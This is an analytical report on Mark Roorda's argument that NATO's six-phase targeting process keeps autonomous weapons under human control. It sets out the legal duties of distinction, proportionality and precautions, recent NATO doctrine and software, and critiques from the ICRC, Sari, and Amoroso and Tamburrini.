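# Mark Roorda's argument that NATO's targeting process keeps autonomous weapons under human control

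## Roorda's paper and the dispute it entered

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Governments, lawyers and campaign groups have disputed since the early 2010s whether anyone may use such weapons, and under what conditions. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's targeting process*, argued that states may lawfully use them in many situations. In his view, people control a weapon through the whole process of planning an attack and deciding to launch it, so a weapon that picks its own target after launch can still be under human control. His example is the six-phase procedure that NATO follows to choose targets and the means to attack them.

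### The author and his paper

In 2015 Mark Roorda was a doctoral candidate in law at the University of Amsterdam and the Netherlands Defence Academy, where he studied the legitimacy of using unmanned weapons for targeting. He had joined the Royal Netherlands Marine Corps in 2004, according to the contributor notes in Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, the NATO volume that contains his chapter. He held a bachelor's degree in military sciences from the academy and a master's in public international law from Utrecht. Before he wrote about targeting, he served in Afghanistan as a forward air controller and artillery observer, directing aircraft and guns on to their targets. He and Frans Osinga also wrote a history of targeting, *From Douhet to drones, air warfare, and the evolution of targeting* (2016).

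Roorda posted a working version of the paper on SSRN, an online archive for research papers, in the spring of 2015. His references include web pages that he consulted on 28 March, and by 26 May the paper had reached the Dutch government advisers who cite it in the Advisory Council on International Affairs' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). In October it appeared as chapter 7 of *Autonomous Systems: Issues for Defence Policymakers*, which Andrew Williams and Paul Scharre edited for the NATO headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, that develops the alliance's future capabilities. In his opening footnote, Roorda thanks four people for their comments, including the law professor Terry Gill, who sat on the committee that wrote the Dutch report, and Merel Ekelhof, who attended the committee's meetings as an observer.

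The volume grew out of a 2013–2014 research project whose participants included Roorda, 19 nations, NATO and the European Union. It carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the contributors' own, so the chapter does not represent alliance policy, though its title and publisher may suggest otherwise. The editors placed the chapter under operational risk rather than with the legal chapters, which is reasonable because about half of it describes military procedure.

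### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Roorda adopted the definition then in common use, under which an autonomous weapon is a system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. Only those two functions count, so an aircraft does not qualify merely because it can refuel itself in flight. A weapon can meet the definition even if people are able to intervene. The Advisory Council on International Affairs used a narrower definition that covered only weapons whose attack no human can stop after launch. Two rounds of expert talks at the United Nations, in 2014 and 2015, produced no agreed definition.

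Weapons with some autonomy date back at least to the Second World War, when Germany had a torpedo that ran for 400 metres, then switched on microphones and steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. Machines now do more of the choosing, and writers on the subject usually sort weapons by the role left to a human in "the loop", the process of deciding what to attack and attacking it.

With a human *in* the loop, a person selects the target, or the particular group of targets, and the weapon carries out the attack. Guided munitions like this have been in service for decades. An operator can retarget the latest Tomahawk cruise missile in flight, but cannot recall a fire-and-forget missile after launch.

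With a human *on* the loop, the weapon picks individual targets of a type that people have set in advance, while an operator watches and can intervene. The Goalkeeper, a gun system that defends frigates against incoming missiles, and the Patriot air-defence system both work this way. This supervision is limited, because an engagement may be over so quickly that the operator cannot prevent a wrong shot and can only shut the system down afterwards.

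With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can halt the attack after activation. The usual example is the Harpy, an Israeli unmanned aircraft that searches a designated area and attacks enemy radar installations that meet its criteria. Its operators do not know which radar it will hit. In 2015 the Dutch advisers could name only a few weapons of this kind, and they added that people still set the type of target, the area and the duration beforehand. Those prior choices matter most to Roorda.

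### Three legal duties

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how parties to a war may fight. Roorda could treat it as agreed that this law applies to weapons with autonomous functions. The dispute was over how anyone could use such weapons and still comply with it, and it centred on three duties in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

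*Distinction* requires attackers to direct attacks only at military targets. An object is a military target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Combatants are targets unless they are out of the fight, for instance through surrender or wounds, and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. A battery of rocket launchers is a lawful target. A school is not, but it may become one if soldiers start firing from it, so a fixed list of permitted objects is not enough to determine what may be attacked.

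*Proportionality* applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Bombing a single army lorry parked in a crowded market would break this rule, even though the lorry is a lawful target.

*Precautions* are the feasible steps an attacker must take to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. A commander who can destroy an arms factory equally well at noon or at midnight should choose midnight if the workers have gone home by then. The attacker must also check that the target is what it seems, choose a suitable weapon, call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and warn civilians where circumstances permit.

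The wording of the last two rules (harm one may *expect*, advantage *anticipated*, steps that are *feasible*) refers to what a person could know and do when deciding. Roorda relies heavily on this wording. He reads the duties as concerning the effects of human decisions to attack, and holds that no rule requires the weapon itself to make the assessments.

### The case against the weapons

Roorda lists three concerns about autonomous weapons. One is whether machines will be technically able to make the judgements that the law of armed conflict requires. He quotes several writers who doubted it. The legal scholar Markus Wagner wrote that the software must be able to determine whether a particular target is civilian or military. Noel Sharkey wrote in 2009 that no autonomous robot had the sensing needed to tell combatants from innocents. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights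 clinic argued in a 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*, that weighing proportionality takes more than balancing quantities, and that nobody could program a robot to duplicate the human psychology involved.

Another concern is ethical. Critics hold that even a machine that got every judgement right would be deciding about the use of force, and perhaps about life and death, and that such decisions belong to people. Heyns (2017), who had earlier studied these weapons as a UN special rapporteur, put the technical and ethical concerns as two questions, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?", and connected the second with the right to dignity.

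The remaining issue is who is accountable for a wrongful killing that results from the weapon's own functioning. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe the case that people fear, in which a weapon that is lawful when it works properly malfunctions and strikes the wrong target. People designed, tested and deployed the weapon, but its operator did not choose that target, so it is possible that no one will be held responsible.

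Roorda mentions one further objection in a footnote, that reducing the risk to one's own side makes war more likely. He calls the objection legitimate but sets it aside as a political matter, since nearly every measure that protects soldiers, from bulletproof vests to armed drones, has a similar effect.

By the time Roorda wrote, these concerns had produced an organised movement. In 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban before the weapons come into general use and had more than 50 member groups by early 2015. In a report to the UN Human Rights Council in April 2013, Heyns asked for a moratorium to give states time to reach an agreement. Experts then discussed the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. They met in May 2014 and again from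 13 to 17 April 2015, and Wareham (2015) recorded the second meeting for the campaign. On 28 July 2015, between the two versions of Roorda's paper, more than a thousand scientists and entrepreneurs published an open letter in favour of banning offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

States have still not agreed on a ban. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules at the convention's review conference in November 2026 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*), and the conference settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It is unclear whether that instrument will be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes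 the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

### The demand for meaningful human control

The open letter's phrase "meaningful human control" was then about two years old. Horowitz and Scharre trace it to a 2013 report on British policy by Article 36, a UK campaign group. The group shares its name with article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review whether new weapons are legal. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, also credit the group with making the idea central to the debate.

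Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer gives the signal, without clear awareness of what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude that second case, but how much more it excludes was, and still is, in dispute.

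Horowitz and Scharre tried to specify what "meaningful human control" means in a March 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. They examined what advocates of the idea had said and how armed forces use existing weapons, and arrived at three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully. Third, the weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that effective control is possible. None of this requires a person to watch the target at the moment of impact. By their account, a fighter pilot has meaningful human control even when firing at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range, with seconds to decide and only sensors and computers to rely on.

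They also found that people who used the phrase "meaningful human control" fell into two schools. One school sees it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that their users can comply with the existing law of war. The other sees it as a new requirement on top of that law, or an old one that nobody had needed to spell out, and thinks a weapon that fails it should be illegal even if every attack with it would satisfy the rules of distinction and proportionality.

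Roorda belongs to the first school and goes further than most of its members. He quotes with approval Article 36's view that control over weapons is fundamental to governing the use of force. He also agrees with the three components, but observes that the lawful use of *any* weapon depends on them, and concludes that the concept seems redundant given existing law and sound military procedure. He thinks the concept should inform standards for the human operator and should not be used to ban a technology.

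### Roorda's diagnosis

Roorda thought the calls for a ban understandable, given the prospect of machines using force without human direction or oversight, but he argued that this prospect misdescribes how armed forces use weapons. He wrote that the usual term, definition and concerns share "a singular focus on the platform and its technological capabilities", and so leave out the people who must decide whether to use a particular weapon at all. Asking whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian assumes that the machine has to make that distinction. But a commander might send a weapon that recognises only tanks into an empty stretch of desert where only enemy tanks are present. The weapon would not need to recognise civilians, because the commander would have chosen a place where there were none.

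He makes the same complaint about the phrase "out of the loop", which is accurate only if the loop is defined very narrowly. Wagner had written that autonomous weapons "remove a combatant from the decision-making process over a particular situation altogether". Roorda replied that Wagner could not have been thinking of the wider process, in which people set the goals, gather the intelligence, select and develop targets, and choose the weapon and the conditions of its use.

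Roorda believed the word "autonomous" was part of the trouble. It suggests that the machine governs itself, which makes it easy to treat the machine as though it were a soldier with a soldier's legal obligations. In a footnote he proposes to stop combining the word with "weapon" or "system". He puts it in quotation marks in his title, and for much of the text he writes instead of weapons "programmed to perform targeting tasks without direct human input". The substitute is clumsy and not quite neutral, because "direct" implies that there is always indirect human input, which is the point he wants to establish. He would call a machine truly autonomous only if it took over the entire targeting process, from formulating the goals to deciding when and where to launch, an idea he found very disturbing and very unrealistic.

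His proposal about the word did not catch on. The Advisory Council on International Affairs kept "autonomous weapon" in the report that cites him, though the council agreed that such a weapon "does not make any decisions" and only acts on rules people have given it.

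## Where humans decide in NATO's six-phase targeting cycle

Roorda locates human control in the wider targeting process set out in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2008), usually called AJP-3.9. The doctrine is guidance for commanders and their staffs and, according to its preface, "requires judgment in application". It therefore describes how officers ought to work rather than what they did in any particular war.

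One of Roorda's examples is a platform programmed to find and attack enemy tanks in a certain area. He discusses only its launch. The account here of how it moves through the rest of the cycle is this report's illustration, based on the doctrine.

### Political direction

The process starts with the North Atlantic Council, the political body on which every member state has a seat. It decides on the military mission and its overall aims. NATO's strategic commander then proposes target sets, which are broad groups such as ground forces, electric power or transport. The Council can approve all or some of them and add restrictions. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, sets more specific goals and may choose targets only from the approved sets. An officer who wants to attack something outside them has to send a request up the chain of command.

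Approving a set does not make everything in it a lawful target. A power station in an approved set keeps its protection unless it qualifies as a military target. A no-strike list also covers objects that the law protects or that the Council has ruled out for policy reasons.

In the tank example, the Council approves ground forces as a target set. The joint force commander decides to stop an armoured column from reaching a port before anyone has chosen a weapon or identified any of the tanks.

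### The six phases

In phase 1 the targeting staff turn the commander's goals into concrete tasks. This is the first time in the cycle that anyone considers physical violence, and the duty of distinction applies at once. The staff may plan to "destroy" or "neutralise" only military targets, though they may also plan to "inform" civilians. They also decide how to measure success. Here the task might be to destroy tanks on the desert road to the port, and the measure might be how many get through.

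Phase 2 narrows the broad sets to actual targets. Specialists called targeteers study the enemy, work out which targets matter most and collect the information an attack would require. The staff then validate each target by checking that it complies with the commander's guidance, international law and the rules of engagement, and that the intelligence is credible. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the law requires the staff to pick the one that endangers civilians least. A coordination board ranks the targets, and the joint force commander approves the list.

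Moving tanks fit this phase less well than a bridge does. Roorda distinguishes a fully developed target, "enemy vehicle X at location Y", from vehicles of an approved type that nobody has yet located or checked individually. The tank hunter is meant for the second kind. People approve the type of vehicle and the area, but nobody validates the particular vehicle that the tank hunter will hit.

In phase 3, the staff compare the available means of attack, which Roorda says include weapons that select their own targets. They may rule out a weapon under the proportionality rule, or prefer another because of the duty to take precautions. Their estimate of civilian harm accounts for the direction and time of the attack, the terrain, the weather and any civilians nearby. Harm is harder to estimate for an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks than for a bomb aimed at a known building, because the staff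 do not know where in the area the weapon will fire. They might recommend it for open desert but reject it for villages along a road.

In phase 4 the joint force commander matches weapons to targets and assigns the job to a unit. Roorda calls this "a conscious decision", though he concedes that when weapons are scarce, staffs often choose targets to suit the weapons they have. He attaches no new legal duty to this phase, but the unit now receives the restrictions from the earlier checks. These can be strict or lenient, depending on how far the commander trusts the unit to comply with the law. The tank hunter might be limited to one type of tank, an area ten kilometres square and two hours of daylight, with no launch while refugees are using the road.

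In phase 5, the assigned unit repeats the earlier steps in more detail. It looks at civilians' daily movements, how fragments will scatter and the risk of secondary explosions. Officers must revisit the decision if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold, and they must cancel the attack if the target turns out not to be military. A commander then approves the operation and somebody launches the platform, which is a step that cannot be reversed with this weapon.

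From then on the platform searches the area, compares its sensor readings with a stored database and fires when it finds a match. The weapon acts only in this part of the cycle. Phase 2 did not specify which vehicle to hit, so the match determines it.

People take over again in phase 6. Analysts assess the damage and how well the weapon performed, then recommend whether to attack again. After a tank-hunting mission, they would first have to establish what the platform had hit. Their findings feed back into phase 1, and a second launch requires a new assessment because the situation may have changed. In practice, the phases overlap, and staffs go back and forth between them.

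### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

This sequence suits *deliberate targeting*, in which staff know about a target early enough to plan an attack on it. They may schedule the attack for a particular time or keep it on call. *Dynamic targeting* covers targets that staff identify or select too late to plan for in this way, including some that nobody expected. For example, a mobile rocket launcher that leaves its shelter, fires and drives off may be exposed for only a few minutes.

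For dynamic targets, NATO uses a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Fixing a target means identifying and locating it. The "target" step includes the checks on civilian harm, the rules of engagement and the restricted lists, along with the final approval. To save time, officers get categories of target approved in advance, store information where they can retrieve it quickly, and do the remaining planning in parallel.

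Under NATO's 2008 doctrine, a compressed cycle still includes every step, with no less rigour. But if a target threatens the force or the mission seriously enough, a commander may accept more risk and collateral damage and attack it as soon as someone detects it. Even when officers complete every step, they have less time to find a second source or to watch for civilians. The doctrine also lets commanders approve certain targets in advance, provided that the proportionality test is repeated at final authorisation. With the tank hunter, final authorisation comes before anyone has found the tank, which makes it harder to argue that control before launch is enough.

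NATO's targeting cycle does not govern self-defence, and Roorda notes that troops who respond to an enemy attack do not need approval for each shot. His argument from NATO procedure therefore applies better to planned attacks and attacks on targets of opportunity than to close combat.

### Later editions of the doctrine

NATO has revised the doctrine twice since Roorda used it. The 2016 edition of *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* widened the scope to the full range of military capabilities, used against a range of actors and not only an adversary. The 2021 edition replaced it and was current in June 2026.

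The 2021 edition keeps the six phases but moves the ranking of targets from phase 2 to phase 4, where the commander gives final approval. Phase 2 now ends at a Target Validation Board, which the commander or a delegate chairs with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. The edition also defines a "target engagement authority", the power to approve an attack, and calls for formal records of decisions and advice, especially in phases 2 and 4. It describes the method for estimating civilian harm as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement for it. These changes support Roorda's argument somewhat, because they make it easier to identify the person who decided.

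The allies do not share a single legal standard for doubtful targets. Under the 2021 text, an object normally used for civilian purposes is presumed, in case of doubt, not to be contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation and denies that customary law contains this presumption. Allies deciding what level of certainty to require before the tank hunter fires could therefore start from different rules.

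### Ekelhof's study of targeting in practice

Doctrine is only partial evidence of how officers behave. For *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) supplemented doctrine with formal interviews and informal conversations with more than fifty practitioners, and attended targeting courses, exercises and war games. She was then a doctoral candidate at VU University Amsterdam, and the Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs had commissioned her research.

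Much like Roorda, she mainly argues that people exercise control throughout the targeting process, so people who debate only the weapon overlook most of that control. Target selection, for instance, takes place largely in phase 2, often before anyone has thought about a weapon. She describes staff studying a whole enemy system, such as air defences or oil supply, to find the parts whose loss would matter. This can take many months. An attack on the wrong part of an oil refinery could start a large fire, endanger the population and ruin the plant beyond repair, so the staff need someone who understands refineries.

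She also cites work by the Center for Naval Analyses on American drone strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan. That work concluded that reducing civilian casualties depends on the entire process, including planning and training, not just the aircraft. This is some of the better evidence for Roorda's complaint about fixation on the platform.

In *Autonomous weapons*, a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Ekelhof describes the case of an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Staff on the ground have already identified the compound, done a legal review and estimated the civilian harm. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to within range and presses the release switch when the computer indicates. Satellite guidance then steers the bomb to the target. The pilot never sees the target, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no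 legal analysis.

Ekelhof suggests it may be better to ask whether the military organisation has meaningful human control than whether this pilot does. She calls control by the organisation "distributed control". She differs from Roorda, who also describes a long chain of decisions but puts most weight on the final one. In her example, the person who takes the final action knows rather little and relies on the work of others.

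The case shows that armed forces already accept attacks in which the operator cannot see the target. But it is weaker support for the tank hunter, because people chose the compound before the aircraft took off, while nobody chooses the specific tank.

Ekelhof also notes that NATO members ran short of prepared targets during the Balkan operations of the late 1990s, the Libyan campaign of 2011 and the opening stage of the war on Islamic State. When that happens, staffs mostly react to events and rush the careful work of phase 2. More personnel would not be enough to close the gap, so armed forces turn to software. But software that filters data and labels what it finds also shapes what officers believe about the battlefield, and each step in the chain limits the choices of people at later steps. Ekelhof warns that if armed forces adopt such tools without considering these effects, the result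 could be "an unacceptable loss of human control". She adds that states might drop their self-imposed limits in a major war.

### Software inside the planning process

Roorda's argument depends on people doing the planning. In footnote 33, he allowed one exception, a machine in charge of the entire process, but thought it unrealistic because states would seem to have no compelling reason to develop weapons they could not control. The footnote does not cover cases in which software does part of the work and people approve the result.

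Such cases existed by the time of Ekelhof's study. In phase 3, staff used one program to estimate how effective a weapon would be and another, DCiDE, to estimate collateral damage. For phase 2, the Pentagon had set up Project Maven, whose first task was to automate the analysis of drone video. Analysts were spending about 80 per cent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets, and they could process only a small share of the footage. Ekelhof described software that proposes specific targets as a step beyond these tools.

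NATO has since adopted a system that carries the project's name. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) announced that on 25 March 2025 the alliance had finalised its purchase of Maven Smart System NATO from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which is responsible for NATO's military operations. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that the purchase took six months and that, according to a NATO representative, Maven was already active in nine member states. By August the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs NATO's largest exercises, was calling the system the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting.

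American regional commands were also relying heavily on Maven to share and analyse planning data by 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). In Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems by September 2026.

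The clearest description of how NATO uses Maven is second-hand. In July 2026 the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал relayed a report in The Times that the alliance was using the system to track Russian troops, analyse intelligence and plan operations (*НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*). Tracking troops and analysing intelligence belong to phase 2, and to the find, fix and track steps of dynamic targeting. Help with planning probably extends to phases 3 and 4. In a summary quoted by Janes, NATO says the system "enhances intelligence fusion and targeting" and accelerates decision-making. This is too general to show whether Maven ranks targets or proposes individual ones.

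NATO's 2021 doctrine is still the best guide to which decisions stay with people. The commander, or a board acting for the commander, validates targets. The commander approves the prioritised list and judges proportionality, and an officer with engagement authority approves the attack. Vice Admiral Morley, whom Janes also quotes, wants AI to enhance decisions under clear constraints and says that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

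Roorda's exception therefore remains hypothetical, because on this evidence people still set the goals and give the approvals. But human approval at each phase is not enough to support his argument. Suppose software predicts which road the tanks will take, proposes the search area and reports no civilian traffic, and an officer accepts all three outputs before launching the tank hunter. A person has still made every formal decision, but how much control that person had depends on whether anyone had the time and independent information to find a mistake. Armed forces want the software partly because they are short of time.

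## Whether control before launch is enough

Roorda's argument rests on three premises, although he does not number them:

1. The law of armed conflict judges how people conduct attacks and what effects they expect. No rule requires the weapon itself to distinguish civilians from soldiers or to weigh proportionality.
2. Every weapon has a point of no return, and a human decides whether to let the attack pass it.
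3. Planners can restrict a weapon's use until the person deciding is confident that its effects will be lawful.

Roorda concludes that the use of autonomous weapons is often lawful and that it stays under human control. Either conclusion could be true without the other. A soldier can commit a crime with a rifle he controls perfectly, and a weapon that nobody can influence may happen to hit only lawful targets.

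### Who has to comply with the law

Wagner, Sharkey and Human Rights Watch doubt machines' judgement. Roorda replies that the legal rules are "result oriented", meaning that they require compliance but don't specify how it must be achieved. A capable weapon may achieve it, and so may a crude one if a commander uses it only where it can do no unlawful harm. He writes in a footnote that the debate over whether robots will ever manage the necessary assessments is "both speculative and irrelevant".

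"Result oriented" is a slightly misleading label, because the legal test does not rely on hindsight. Under the NATO doctrine Roorda quotes, the test is whether commanders took the precautions that were reasonably feasible at the time, and recklessness, negligence and wilful blindness are no excuse. Whether civilians die therefore does not determine whether a commander broke the law.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants new treaty limits on autonomous weapons, yet it accepts much of this premise. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), people must fulfil the legal duties, and they must make their assessments before activation because nobody intervenes afterwards. But its standard is stricter than Roorda's. He asks the decision maker to be satisfied about the expected effects, while the ICRC asks users to ensure that every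 possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and period of operation, allowing for foreseeable changes. A commander launching the tank hunter would have to consider every vehicle that might match the stored profile at any hour of the flight.

The duty to cancel an attack if the target proves not to be military is harder to reconcile with Roorda's argument. He lists this duty and notes that precautions still apply while an attack is being carried out, but he also says that nobody can influence the tank hunter after launch. If a drone films the supposed tank column ten minutes later and shows a line of tractors, the officers watching cannot call off the attack.

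A defender of Roorda could reply that nobody can recall a bullet either, and the law does not forbid rifles. But a bullet is in the air for a second or two, while a platform may search for hours, and much more can come to light in that time. The duty of precautions also covers the choice of weapon, so an attacker with a recallable weapon available would need a good reason not to use it. The duty to cancel counts heavily against long flights, though it does not rule out the tank hunter altogether.

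Sari (2026) raises a more basic challenge in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which analyses the duty to verify targets and also relies on NATO's targeting cycle. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. He argues that the duty applies to the specific object, not its category. Someone can know that rocket launchers are military targets without knowing whether a sensor has found a rocket launcher or a lorry. When a weapon chooses its own target, there is no specific object to verify at launch, so nobody can fulfil the duty by then. He makes the same point about proportionality, since the expected civilian harm depends on what is near the actual target.

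If Sari is right, some of the work the law requires remains after the last human decision, and it goes undone unless the weapon does it. The technical question that Roorda dismissed as irrelevant then matters. Sari does not conclude that the weapons are unlawful, however. In his view, the treaty does not reserve verification for humans, so a machine may do it if it is good enough. But where people could feasibly verify a target more reliably, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. He disagrees with the Red Cross, which holds that each attack begins when the weapon is activated and that people can and must assess it then. Roorda's argument depends on something like the Red Cross's view of timing, but he does not argue for that view.

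### The point of no return

Roorda defines the *central decision* as the choice to let an attack pass the point of no return, after which humans can no longer influence the weapon's direct violent effects. It usually coincides with pulling a trigger or pressing a button, but it can also be a decision not to act, as when an operator watches a Goalkeeper gun track a missile and could stop it but does not.

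In Roorda's examples, a sniper passes the point of no return when he pulls the trigger. For a cruise missile that its operators can reprogram in flight, the point comes well after launch, when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For the tank hunter, it comes at the launch of the platform, before either a person or the machine has found a tank.

It is hard to dispute that every weapon has a last point at which a human can decide, but what the human decides there varies greatly. The sniper decides who will be shot. The person who can last reprogram the missile decides which target it will strike. The person who launches the tank hunter decides only on a type of vehicle, an area and a period. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats this as the core problem with autonomous weapons: something in the environment triggers the strike, so the user neither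 chooses nor knows the specific target, time or place.

Roorda's wording on control is not quite consistent. He writes that after the point of no return "control is lost over the direct outcome", and three pages later that humans "remain in control by virtue of the central decision". Both statements can be true only if the remaining control is over whether and how to use the weapon, not over what it then does. The extent of that control depends on how many outcomes are still possible. Someone who releases a boulder on an open hillside decides just as deliberately as someone who releases it into a walled chute, but has much less control over where it lands. So the central decision gives humans little control unless the planners have already narrowed the possible outcomes.

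Wood (2026) defends the same position in more detail, against critics who demand human oversight during the attack itself. He argues that a weapon can extend its user's will if the user sets its limits in advance, even when nobody can intervene later. He gives the example of a smart thermostat that its owner can adjust only early in the morning. Later that day, a colleague who gets ill in the cold visits, and the thermostat lowers the temperature because the owner is wearing a thick sweater. Wood says the thermostat was under the owner's control throughout, and that the owner failed to think of the colleague.

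This argument is persuasive about blame if the owner could have foreseen the visit, but less persuasive about control if he could not. If the colleague turned up unannounced, the owner would have a new reason to change the temperature but no way to do it. An attack with the tank hunter can go wrong in the same way, with far worse results.

### Restricting the weapon

Much therefore depends on the claim that planners can make the effects predictable enough. Roorda says that the person making the central decision must judge whether the expected effects will be lawful and meet operational requirements, and that the answer depends on knowledge of at least five factors:

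- the situation at the time of the decision
- how the weapon is expected to function and what effects it will have
- how the situation might change before the effect takes place
- the accuracy of the intelligence behind these assessments
- the operational and legal requirements

If the decision maker is not convinced, planning should continue or the attack should not go ahead.

Planners can reduce the uncertainty in many ways. They can name more specific targets, or choose types of target that do not resemble civilian objects in the same area. They can shrink the area, shorten the operation, and in particular shorten the time between the decision and its effect. They can pick uncluttered surroundings, set up a perimeter, warn civilians or collect more intelligence. They can also test the weapon further, reprogram it or use a different one.

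A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much these limits can achieve. Suppose the tank hunter mistakes 2 per cent of civilian heavy vehicles for tanks and meets each vehicle once. The expected number of wrong matches is the area, times the density of such vehicles, times the error rate:

- In 100 square kilometres with 0.5 civilian heavy vehicles per square kilometre, it meets 50 vehicles and makes one wrong match on average.
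- In 10 square kilometres with 0.05 per square kilometre, it meets half a vehicle on average and makes 0.01 wrong matches, or one in a hundred missions.

The weapon is equally error-prone in both cases, but the risk per mission falls a hundredfold. This is the strongest support for Roorda's claim that critics looked too narrowly at the machine. It also shows that a low error rate alone doesn't make the weapon's matches reliable. If the larger area contains only one real tank, and the weapon always recognises it, about half of all matches will be wrong.

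Roorda does not say how confident the decision maker must be that a target is lawful, and states set different standards. Sari reports that Norway requires a target to be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". A weapon whose matches are wrong half the time would not meet even Norway's standard.

The calculation also shows how the method can fail. Suppose a bridge closes after launch and fifty lorries take a detour through the smaller area. The expected number of wrong matches rises from 0.01 to about one, and nobody can call the platform back. Roorda includes possible changes among his five factors, so a careful planner would ask about detours. But planners can allow only for changes they foresee, and an enemy has good reason to cause others. The error rate may also change if the enemy uses decoys or the weapon passes the same lorry several times.

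Boulanin and colleagues recommend combining three kinds of control: limits on how the weapon is used, control of the environment, and human supervision with the ability to intervene. Roorda's list covers the first two thoroughly, but it includes no measure for supervising the weapon after launch, which is the kind of control that would help with the lorries.

### Dynamic targets, civilians and surrender

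The most direct published criticism comes from Amoroso and Tamburrini in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. They criticise the Dutch government's version of the idea and cite Roorda in a footnote as further reading. Sari and Wood's arguments are also relevant to his position, but they are responding to other people.

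Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that control at the planning stage may have some value for deliberate targeting, but find it "largely unhelpful" for dynamic targeting. They also object that it leaves the weapon with "humanly unrestrained autonomy" after deployment. Where civilians are present, the state still owes them a duty of care, but its agents can no longer influence events to fulfil it. The problem is worse when a weapon loiters for a long time, because the conditions that justified its launch may disappear.

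The best reply is in Roorda's list of planning limits. He recommends limiting operations that lead to dynamic targeting, keeping the time before the effect short, choosing areas where the situation is easy to assess, and not launching if doubts remain. On this reading, the weapon's autonomy is quite limited, and a commander who sent it into a busy town would be ignoring his advice.

The reply counters the charge of permissiveness, but it also makes the weapons much less useful. Armed forces want a weapon like the tank hunter largely because it can find targets whose position nobody knows. If they use it only where little is likely to change, they give up much of that advantage. Roorda's conclusion about "many situations" may therefore apply to rather few.

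Amoroso and Tamburrini rank human control on five levels, from a person who selects each target down to a program that selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. They consider the lowest level, which includes the tank hunter, incompatible with meaningful human control. For targets with people inside, they want a human to approve each attack, even in deserts or on the high seas, because soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender. Roorda's planning limits mostly keep civilians out of the weapon's path, which does not protect a tank crew that has just signaled surrender.

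Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept less control over defensive systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming projectiles under human supervision. In a later article, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, they again argue against applying one standard of control to every weapon and use. Roorda also thinks the right restrictions depend on the circumstances, but he leaves that judgement to commanders, while Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree internationally on when less control is enough.

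### Why better weapons may face tighter limits

Roorda recognizes that, on his view, a commander might place tighter limits on a more sophisticated weapon, even though it may be able to operate lawfully in more complex surroundings, because it is harder to understand how it would respond. Staff can become familiar with a simple weapon more easily than with one that runs on millions of lines of code, some of which will contain errors.

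Sari compares the Harpy with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb. The Harpy searches for radar emissions, which are what make its targets military. The SPICE-250 can recognise targets by their appearance, using features learned from examples. According to its maker, a pilot normally assigns it a target, but Sari considers a version that would search an area for several types of target by itself. That version could attack more kinds of object than the Harpy, but its reliability would depend on how well the learned features correspond to what makes an object a lawful target.

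The ICRC argues that if users cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, using it amounts to blind firing, and the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and therefore prohibited. Roorda's reasoning leads to much the same conclusion, since no commander could honestly be confident of such a weapon's effects.

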